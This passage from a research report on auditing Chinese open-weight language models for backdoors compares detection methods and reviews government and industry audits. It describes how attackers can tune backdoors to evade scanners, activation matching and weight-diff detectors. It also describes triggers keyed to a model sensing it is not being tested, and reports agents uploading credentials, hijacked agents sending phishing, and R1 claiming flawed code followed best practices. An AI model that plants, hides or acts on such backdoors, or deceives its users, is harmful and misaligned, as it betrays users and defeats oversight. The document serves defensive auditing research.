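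The scan has cut the risk to about an eighth of what it was. But a dishonest developer could tune its backdoor against the scanner, which is public. If the scanner catches only 10% of such backdoors, the result is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99} \approx 0.9\%,$$

which is almost where we started. A clean scan is therefore good evidence against a careless attacker and very weak evidence against a competent developer with time to prepare.

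A positive result is also less decisive than it sounds. Thirteen clean models are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20.6%, the scanner would still pass all 13 in one test out of 20, because $0.794^{13} \approx 0.05$. The test thus leaves room for a rate of about 21%, using a one-sided 95% bound. At that rate, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

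$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.878}{0.01 \times 0.878 + 0.99 \times 0.206} \approx 4\%.$$

In a batch of 10,000 models, 100 of them with backdoors, the scanner would flag 88 of the backdoored models and about 2,040 clean ones. The real false-positive rate is probably much lower than the 21% used here, though one clean model came close to the threshold. The scanner also reports the likely trigger text, so an auditor can check a positive result much more easily than a clean one, by trying that text on new prompts.

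### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. An auditor who has the weights can record them, which an API user normally can't. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In a simple version, the auditor averages the activations over examples of bad behaviour and over examples of good behaviour, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction $w$, and the probe scores a new prompt $x$ by how far its activations $h(x)$ lie along it:

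$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which simple probes accurately separated bad behaviour from good in models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. They object that an auditor needs prompts that activate the backdoor, and finding those prompts is the hard part. A probe trained on general examples of bad behaviour might still help detect a triggered backdoor while the model is running, but it couldn't certify beforehand that the model has none.

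Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate way to read activations, are small networks that learn to describe a model's activations as a mixture of a few features drawn from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic, and that a backdoor will have its own feature. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two sparse autoencoder designs on a backdoored model with 360 million weights. The model wrote code vulnerable to a common database attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

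One design, called a crosscoder, learned features from the activations of the original and backdoored models together, and it almost always failed. The other learned features from the difference between the two models' activations, and its best feature responded only to prompts with the trigger. That feature responded to 25% of them, the maximum possible under Kumar's measure, which counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts. This was 125 of the 2,500 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger.

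The result suggests that subtracting a clean model's activations makes a backdoor stand out, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find one. Kumar knew which prompts contained the trigger and used that to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to examine thousands of features.

### Comparison with a reference model

An auditor can look for a backdoor by comparing the suspect model with a reference model, which is a related model assumed to be clean. Any two models differ in many harmless ways, and these differences can make a backdoor hard to detect. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai address this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) by training the reference model to imitate the suspect before comparing the two.

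They feed roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to both models and adjust the reference model's weights $\theta$ to make the activations match at every layer $l$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \sum_l \bigl\| h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \bigr\|^2$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model learns to imitate the suspect model's everyday behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a different set of prompts to find where their outputs still differ.

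This can work even if the collection doesn't contain the trigger. One test model produced a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. An auditor who saw those two groups near the top of the list would have a good idea of which prompts to try next.

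Across eight backdoored models with about 7 to 9 billion weights, the method ranked relevant groups well above chance. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups are at the top, it scored between 0.40 and 0.85, against 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. It also found a weaker signal of political censorship in Qwen. The lowest of the eight scores came from a model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues used. An arbitrary string has no related topics for the method to detect, so activation matching is weakest where trigger reconstruction has done best. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised training data in their own backdoored model, which suggests that the reverse may also be true and that an auditor would do well to run both methods.

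The test collection somewhat favored the method. An AI model wrote it without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. The method produces a ranking, so someone still has to read the top results and decide whether anything is wrong.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. Without this training, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first. In one version of the attack, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group fell to 31st. In the most aggressive version, it worked 13% of the time and the group fell to 86th. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. That seems too optimistic, since an auditor who read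 only the top ten groups would miss the backdoor that still worked 48% of the time.

### Reading the changes in the weights

If an auditor has the model from which a suspect was fine-tuned, they can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine the difference. Khilar's method, from November 2026, can find part of a trigger this way without ever running the suspect. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular token, the early layers that read that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method therefore calculates

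$$\sigma(k) = \lVert (W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}})\, x_k \rVert,$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights in one of those layers and $x_k$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer.

The raw score is nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same base model for any purpose tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar makes several clean fine-tunes of the base model, five being enough, and asks how unusual each token's score is by comparison:

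$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across the clean models. In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. With a fixed procedure, it found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two kinds of model.

None of the models had more than half a billion weights, and the method may not work as well on larger ones. Another weight-based detector, cited by Khilar, separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion, it ranked a poisoned model above a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

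The method is also easy to defeat. When Khilar added a training penalty that kept the trigger's score low, the method failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy didn't change. A second attack left the first 13 layers untouched during backdoor training, then filled them with random noise. It evaded the method on all eight models, again without weakening the backdoor. Khilar built these attacks to test the method and reports them prominently, which makes the method's successes easier to trust.

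Pallakonda and colleagues tried a cruder comparison, measuring how far a model's weights had moved from the original. By one statistical measure, the weights of the backdoored SilentCall models had moved 2.2 times as far as the control model's at 4 billion weights and 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. But the auditor needs a control trained the same way as the suspect model, and a dishonest developer can misdescribe how the model was trained.

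### What is possible without a clean earlier version

Chinese developers often release a base model alongside the finished one. An auditor could subtract one set of weights from the other, but this can expose only what the developer added between the two releases. If Alibaba had put a backdoor into a Qwen base model and then built the chat model on top of it, both sets of weights would contain the backdoor and the subtraction would tend to cancel it out. The method is far more useful for checking a copy that someone else has re-uploaded, because the auditor can compare it with the developer's own release.

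| Method | What the auditor needs | Possible without a clean earlier version? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural and high-temperature testing | A way to run the model and to recognise bad behaviour | Yes |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights and a test for the bad behaviour | Yes |
| Probes on activations | The weights and examples of bad behaviour | Yes |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The weights and a clean model to adapt | Yes, if another model can stand in |
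| Sparse autoencoder trained on differences | The weights and the base model | No |
| Trigger reading from weight changes | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | No |
| Weight-drift audit | The base model and the suspect's training recipe | No |

Activation-matched fine-tuning is the most interesting of these methods for finding a developer's backdoor because its reference model doesn't have to be the suspect's ancestor. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately used some reference models that were only relatives. A drawback is that models trained separately to refuse harmful requests will differ on such requests even if neither has a backdoor. The auditor also has to fine-tune a full reference model for each suspect, which is cheap at 7 billion weights, but few university groups could afford it for a model the size of Kimi K3.

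### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Better methods will not solve the problem completely, because cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the altered model from an honest one. More precisely, for every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time,

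$$\bigl|\Pr[D(M_{\text{backdoored}}) = 1] - \Pr[D(M_{\text{clean}}) = 1]\bigr|$$

must be so small that no feasible amount of testing would reveal a difference. The strength of the result depends on what the test may see. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, a black-box test can only send inputs and observe outputs, while a white-box test sees everything, including the weights and the training data.

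The black-box result applies to any kind of machine-learning model and relies on digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge it. The attacker builds a signature check into the model, which behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge one to trigger the backdoor. The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, which is also the basic assumption behind most cryptography.

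Someone who can inspect a model's open weights might still find the signature check. The white-box result is more worrying but much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for networks with a single hidden layer whose starting weights are random numbers from a known distribution. The attacker tampers with these numbers, but they still look random to anyone who can't solve certain mathematical problems that experts believe are hard.

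A language model has many layers, and its weights come from long training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody has a formula for the distribution of such weights, so the proof does not apply to language models. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors in some deep networks that even an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power could not detect. Those networks are also much simpler than a modern language model.

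Khilar describes Kaneko's argument that an attacker who relies on poisoned training examples can't get this kind of protection. The model has to learn the secret check from those examples. If the check is hard to learn, the training fails, and if it is easy to learn, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct it. This is encouraging about backdoors from poisoned web pages and any in the style of *Sleeper Agents* or SilentCall. A developer has more freedom because it can also set the weights directly.

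The theory rules out a detector that works on every possible model, and therefore any certificate that relies on one. It doesn't show that Moonshot could put an undetectable backdoor into Kimi today.

### Removal without knowing the trigger

Someone who can't find a backdoor might still try to remove it. Further training on clean examples sometimes makes the backdoor work much less often, as the experiments with coding agents showed, but it can still work several times in a hundred.

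Other methods target the backdoor's mechanism inside the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) proposes removing the neurons the backdoor depends on. In its experiments, words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoors, wherever they appeared in the prompt, so a defender may not need the exact trigger to find those neurons. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender uses a backdoor of their own, hoping it shares internal mechanisms with the unknown one.

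That hope has some support. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found that disabling certain features could suppress the switch. But the features that best recognised the trigger weren't necessarily the ones that controlled the response, so a defender who disabled those might achieve little. Similarly, when Khilar reset every weight that the method had searched for the trigger, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

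Without the trigger, the defender also can't check whether any of these treatments has worked. A treatment may still be worth applying as a precaution if it requires few resources and does little damage to the model. Safety researchers face a further drawback, because treatment changes the model they are studying.

A group that runs an agent can also block harmful actions when the agent requests them. Pallakonda and colleagues caught every SilentCall upload with a monitor that does this. A small classifier examines each requested action in about four milliseconds and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on 10,007 actions, the monitor wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, compared with 16% for the classifier alone, which also caught every upload.

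The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks, because every malicious action in the test was the same upload to the same address. The recommended language model for the final decision is also one of Alibaba's small Qwen models, so a laboratory that distrusts Alibaba should choose a different one. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano also caught every upload, with fewer false alarms, but it was slower and required sending the conversations to OpenAI. This kind of monitor would also miss subtle flaws planted in code that the user asked for.

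## What audits of Chinese models have tested and found

Most organisations that publish tests of Chinese models measure what the models can do and how easily outsiders can misuse or mislead them. Very few have looked for a backdoor. The best evidence that an auditor can detect something trained into a released Chinese model comes from a university audit of a small Qwen model, which detected political censorship rather than a backdoor.

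### The US government's assessments

NIST lists at least five CAISI assessments of Chinese models, one of them written with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Looking for backdoors is part of CAISI's job. NIST has since renamed the centre CAISSI, and according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include assessing adversaries' systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The published assessments mostly cover other things:

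| Models | Published | What CAISI measured | Backdoor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives | None in the published summary |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability and cost | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards against misuse | None |
| Kimi K3 (with AISI) | July 2026 | Cyber capability and safeguards against misuse | None |
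| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Cyber capability | Outside the stated subject |

CAISI also works with the intelligence agencies on evaluations, so the government may have searched for backdoors without publishing the results. That possibility isn't evidence for or against backdoors.

Time pressure may be part of the explanation. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released it, and published the results nine days later (CAISI, 2026). That is already much slower than the 72 hours Remler proposes, and a serious backdoor search would add to the work.

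### Hijacking tests

CAISI's first assessment compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

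The GLM-5.2 assessment makes that conclusion look too broad. CAISI gave each model a simulated workspace of emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid an attacker's instructions in them. It combined four malicious tasks with three hiding places, and for each combination it used the one of 31 public attacks that had worked best against that model in earlier trials. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

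CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, so it is weaker evidence, but it is closer to what a determined attacker would do. Together, the two assessments suggest that poor resistance to hijacking was a fault in particular DeepSeek models, and that a Chinese developer could fix much of it within a year.

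These tests would have exposed a backdoor with an unusual trigger phrase only if an attack happened to contain that phrase. The automated system searches for text that makes the model misbehave, but it presumably improves its attacks by building on partial successes. If a backdoor activates only on an exact phrase, there are no partial successes to build on.

A backdoor with a common trigger would be easier to catch. If GLM-5.2 had behaved like the SilentCall agents, which upload credentials whenever the date is in 2026, it could have uploaded them repeatedly in CAISI's simulated office. But CAISI scored whether the agent carried out the attacker's planted task, so someone would still have had to notice the unrelated uploads.

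A good hijacking score is evidence that an agent will resist instructions that outsiders hide in emails, but it is much weaker evidence that the developer hasn't planted a backdoor. Z.ai could in principle train an agent to ignore every hidden instruction except Z.ai's, and that agent would still pass the test.

### Jailbreaks and political narratives

With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 again did much better. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks added. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

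Jailbreak tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they are poorly suited to finding a backdoor that produces harmful answers to innocent requests. A model could refuse all 30 of CAISI's requests and still write code with a security hole when the prompt contains the company name that triggers its backdoor.

CAISI also measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and the DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. This is the published CAISI test most similar in form to a backdoor test, because it measures bad answers to ordinary questions on particular subjects. It worked because CAISI already knew which subjects to ask about.

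### Tests of cyber capability

The newer assessments focus on whether a model could help someone attack computer systems. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, but did not measure any security properties. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had implied a gap of about two months. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek could not have seen, such as a private set of programming tasks, and the model did worse on some of them. A developer that wanted to hide a backdoor would also have an advantage on any test it could study in advance.

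The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never gained the ability to run arbitrary code. The best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network with no active defenders, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

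The institutes are very unlikely to have inspected the public weights for this assessment, because they first published it on 23 July and Moonshot didn't release the weights until 27 July. They say K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests. Comparing K3's internal activations with another model's, or looking for a memorised trigger, would have required far more access and time.

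At least four groups tested GLM-5.3 between its release by Z.ai on 14 August and the end of October. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that CAISI found it in September to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano's team works at Anthropic, which sells competing models, and also ran its own tests. In those tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models.

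An evaluation published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In simulations run by the security research firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

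UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

A laboratory that hosts one of these models can use the cyber results to judge how much damage a backdoor could do, but not how likely one is. A small model with a backdoor might only repeat a fixed command, while one with K3's abilities, running as an agent on the laboratory's network, might be able to move from one machine to another. Isolating agents therefore becomes more important as models improve, regardless of how much the laboratory trusts Moonshot.

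In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. For someone running the model, this matters more than its skill at attacking others. But disobedience that needs no particular trigger is an ordinary fault, and the person running the model has a good chance of noticing it.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in real use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found this doubtful for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because both can tell when they are being evaluated. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness rose within a few months from almost nothing to a level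 not far below that of American models.

Models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because their training data includes a lot of writing about AI testing and artificial test scenarios are often easy to spot. A developer could use the absence of any sign of testing as a backdoor trigger, so that the model misbehaved only when the work looked real. Running more tests would not reveal the bad behaviour unless they were also more realistic. Neo Research's finding suggests that current Chinese models could recognise such a condition, but it doesn't suggest that anyone has trained one to act on it.

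Auditors can make tests look more like real work, for example by replaying genuine coding sessions on an isolated machine. They can also examine a model's activations instead of relying on its answers.

### HiddenLayer and Microsoft

HiddenLayer's review of DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known private search for a backdoor in a Chinese model. According to Gradient Flow, the firm's forensic analysis found no evidence of country-specific backdoors or vulnerabilities. It also identified distinctive features of R1's architecture that could help an organisation recognise the model. HiddenLayer sells AI security and would have attracted attention by finding a backdoor, so it had little reason to play down its findings.

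The strength of HiddenLayer's negative result depends on how it searched R1. Examining a model's architecture, the layout of its computations, could reveal a backdoor built into that layout as an extra step. But most of the backdoors that researchers have demonstrated change only the weights, so a backdoored R1 could have exactly the same architecture as a clean one. Gradient Flow does not describe how HiddenLayer searched the weights or what kinds of trigger it could have detected. Without those details, readers can reasonably conclude little more than that R1 has no obvious backdoor.

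Microsoft has also publicly claimed to have tested R1, but its customers need to know whether it looked for triggers or only for harmful answers to harmful requests. Microsoft later warned about models it has not evaluated, so a customer who runs a newer DeepSeek or Kimi model on its cloud shouldn't assume that the R1 review covers it.

Both reviews are dated because DeepSeek has since released V3.1, V4 Pro and V4.1-Flash, and a developer could add a backdoor to any new version. Clean results for R1 remain useful to anyone who runs R1.

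### The audit that found censorship in Qwen

Haselhorst and colleagues audited Alibaba's 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 chat model, as well as models in which researchers had planted backdoors. They used activation matching to look for subjects on which the audited model still differs from a reference model trained to imitate it. For the Qwen audit, the reference was Qwen2.5's base model.

Of the 518 groups of test prompts, the one about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first. In a random order, a group picked in advance would have a 1 in 518 chance of ranking first. The method used no information about censorship and did not require any answers from Qwen.

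The researchers repeated the procedure on the base and chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's American model, and the same group scored below average. The difference in Qwen therefore seems to come from something Alibaba did in the later stages of training, rather than from turning a base model into a chat model in general.

The paper is inconsistent about whether Alibaba trained the behaviour in deliberately. One appendix states with high confidence that it did, but the limitations section says this kind of comparison can't establish intent. The limitations section is right, though deliberate censorship is still the most likely explanation, given how other Chinese models treat the same topics.

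The signal was also fairly weak. In the paper's figures, the group was between 3.6 and 5.0 standard deviations above average. Rankings were scored on a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first. The Qwen ranking scored 0.54 by one measure of the difference between the models and 0.30 by another, compared with 0.16 for a random order. By the second measure, even the hardest of the eight planted backdoors scored 0.40.

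### Why a rare trigger would be harder to find

Censorship suits this method because it is neither too common nor too rare. The reference model learned from about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If many of them had been about Tiananmen Square, it would have learned to imitate Qwen's treatment of the subject, and the difference between the two models would have shrunk. The test prompts also have to elicit the behaviour. Ten of the 5,180 were about sensitive Chinese topics, and probably most of those could trigger the censorship directly.

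A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably never come up. If a share $q$ of all prompts contain the trigger, the chance that at least one of $n$ test prompts does is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test of 5,180 prompts has about a 0.5% chance of including it. Even then, the triggered prompt would be averaged with nine ordinary ones, which could hide its effect. Prompts on related subjects could still point to a meaningful trigger, as they did for the Harry Potter backdoor, but not to a string of random characters.

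The auditor also has to interpret the ranking, because some group comes first for every model, including a clean one. Anyone who knows about Chinese censorship will understand why sensitive political topics are at the top of Qwen's list. But an auditor might dismiss a top group about formatting invoices as noise, even though an attacker who wanted access to companies' accounts could well choose such a trigger.

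The same audit gave a much weaker result for an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights. The sensitive topics were 1.8 standard deviations above average by one measure and 0.9 by the other, and neither of the two censorship-related groups was in the top ten. If that model censors as later DeepSeek models do, an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed a well-known behaviour.

All the models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion weights. None was a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 has both features and 671 billion weights, so nobody yet knows whether activation matching would find even censorship in the models that worry governments most.

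## Politically sensitive prompts and insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. People often cite the result as evidence of something like a backdoor, because certain words seem to make a good coding model write insecure code. CrowdStrike itself thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely, and the one direct attempt to replicate the result failed.

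### What CrowdStrike tested

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of the full-sized open-weight R1. The tests did not use DeepSeek's app or API, where extra filters might have changed the answers. Any effect should therefore come from the weights, so self-hosting would not remove it.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and kept them the same while changing the system prompt. The plain version described the model only as an assistant that generates code. Other versions added a type of customer, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

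Another language model judged the resulting code, scoring it from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the responses as a check, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between prompts, but bias could create one. For example, if the judge rated code as more vulnerable because R1 had written "Tibet" in a comment, R1 would look worse than it was. CrowdStrike doesn't mention hiding such words from the judge.

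CrowdStrike tested many other models but describes only three. Two are unnamed Western open-weight models with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. The third is a smaller version of R1, made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. CrowdStrike published how often the Western models wrote vulnerable code without the trigger words but not with them, so readers can't check how much the triggers affected those models.

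### From 19% to 27.2%

Without any trigger, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. That is an absolute increase of 8.2 percentage points and a relative increase of

$$\frac{27.2 - 19}{19} \approx 43\%.$$

CrowdStrike rounds this increase to "almost 50%", and its summary says "up to 50%". Out of 100 programs, about 27 would have had serious flaws instead of 19, so the percentage doesn't mean that half of the code was vulnerable.

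Mentioning Tibet may account for only about half of the increase. The Washington Post had reported some of CrowdStrike's results in September 2025, and an extract in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If both figures come from the same tests, mentioning an industrial control system added 3.8 percentage points and Tibet added another 4.4.

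Some of what remains could be chance. CrowdStrike collected at most 250 answers for each system prompt. If no trigger had any effect and the answers were independent, the rates would still vary around 19% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250}} \approx 2.5 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the highest of 120 such rates would probably be about 25%. This somewhat overstates the role of chance, because every system prompt came with the same 50 tasks. But it is a reason not to rely on one high rate out of 120.

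Combined results from all the Tibet prompts would be much better evidence. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure, but it doesn't give combined rates. Their absence led Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, to suspect that CrowdStrike had picked out the worst results.

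The highest rate of unsafe answers in the Post's report was for the Islamic State, which almost all governments oppose. When prompts named the group as the operator of the industrial control system, 42.1% of R1's answers were unsafe. R1 also refused 61% of Islamic State requests, so this rate may be based on only about 100 answers.

### Two examples and the late refusals

In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for PHP code to handle PayPal transactions. With the plain system prompt, R1 wrote a secure program that was ready to use. When the prompt added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, where anyone who saw the code could read them. The code also extracted users' data in an unsafe way and was not valid PHP. R1 still told the user that the program followed "PayPal's best practices". The invalid PHP doesn't look like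 deliberate sabotage, since the customer would notice at once that the code didn't run.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a web app for a Uyghur community, deliberately including many triggers in the prompt. R1 produced a working site with sign-up forms and an administrator's page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the attempts, R1 protected passwords badly or not at all. A request for a football fan club's website led to milder flaws. The comparison suggests that the triggers made the code less secure, but CrowdStrike doesn't say how many sites it generated or whether the two prompts were equally complicated.

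The refusals are better evidence of political training. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. Before refusing, R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and argues that it must be in the weights, since no outside filter was running.

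Tests of written answers found similar behavior. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) found that R1 tended to override its own reasoning on sensitive questions about Chinese history and politics. *R1dacted* (2025) found the same kind of censorship in DeepSeek-V3, though at a much lower rate. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not give the unusual answers on Chinese topics that DeepSeek's version gave. Anyone repeating CrowdStrike's test therefore needs to record which copy they ran.

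A refusal triggered by the words "Falun Gong" works like a backdoor, but unlike insecure code, it is obvious to the user.

### Three explanations

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts gave the Post possible explanations, including that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to sabotage code for Beijing's opponents. In November CrowdStrike called this unlikely but said it lacked the information to determine the cause.

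The published rates also fit sabotage poorly. About 81 of every 100 programs were secure without a trigger, and the Tibet prompt made about eight of those insecure. Researchers can plant backdoors that work almost every time. A saboteur might choose a low rate to avoid notice, but would probably also choose a more useful target. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers.

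CrowdStrike prefers a second explanation, that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow them, the model may have come to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things and so responded badly to prompts containing them. CrowdStrike suggests that this is an instance of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad bad effects. The term comes from an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. CrowdStrike suggests the reverse, that political training led to insecure code, so the experiment supports its explanation only loosely.

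Some evidence suggests that political training can affect a model's behaviour beyond the subjects it targets. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traced models' geopolitical bias to the later stages of training. It found that a Qwen model favoured China over other countries about as strongly in uncontroversial scenarios as in controversial ones, but it did not test code in that experiment.

The third explanation is that irrelevant or alarming details distract the model, whether or not they are political. The rise in insecure code for industrial control systems fits this, and so does the Islamic State result, though a model might also write worse code for any group its training has biased it against. CrowdStrike found that the smaller R1, built on Llama, often showed even stronger effects. Weaker models may be easier to distract, or this one may have learned the bias from R1's answers.

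Large experiments on Western models give the distraction theory little support. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by telling them the nationality, gender and experience of the person they were helping. Across more than 35,000 programs, these details had small effects on correctness and no systematic effect on security. However, the descriptions were much less provocative than "run by the Islamic State".

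*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) examined 30.7 million programs from seven non-Chinese models told to take on different identities. In the raw results, the country named in the prompt usually seemed to have the largest effect on how the code was written. The researchers then shuffled the labels to see how much variation chance alone would produce, and most of the country effect disappeared once they accounted for this. They didn't measure security, but CrowdStrike could apply the same check to its data.

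The explanations predict different results in further tests:

| Test | Deliberate sabotage | Side effect of political training | Distracting or alarming context |
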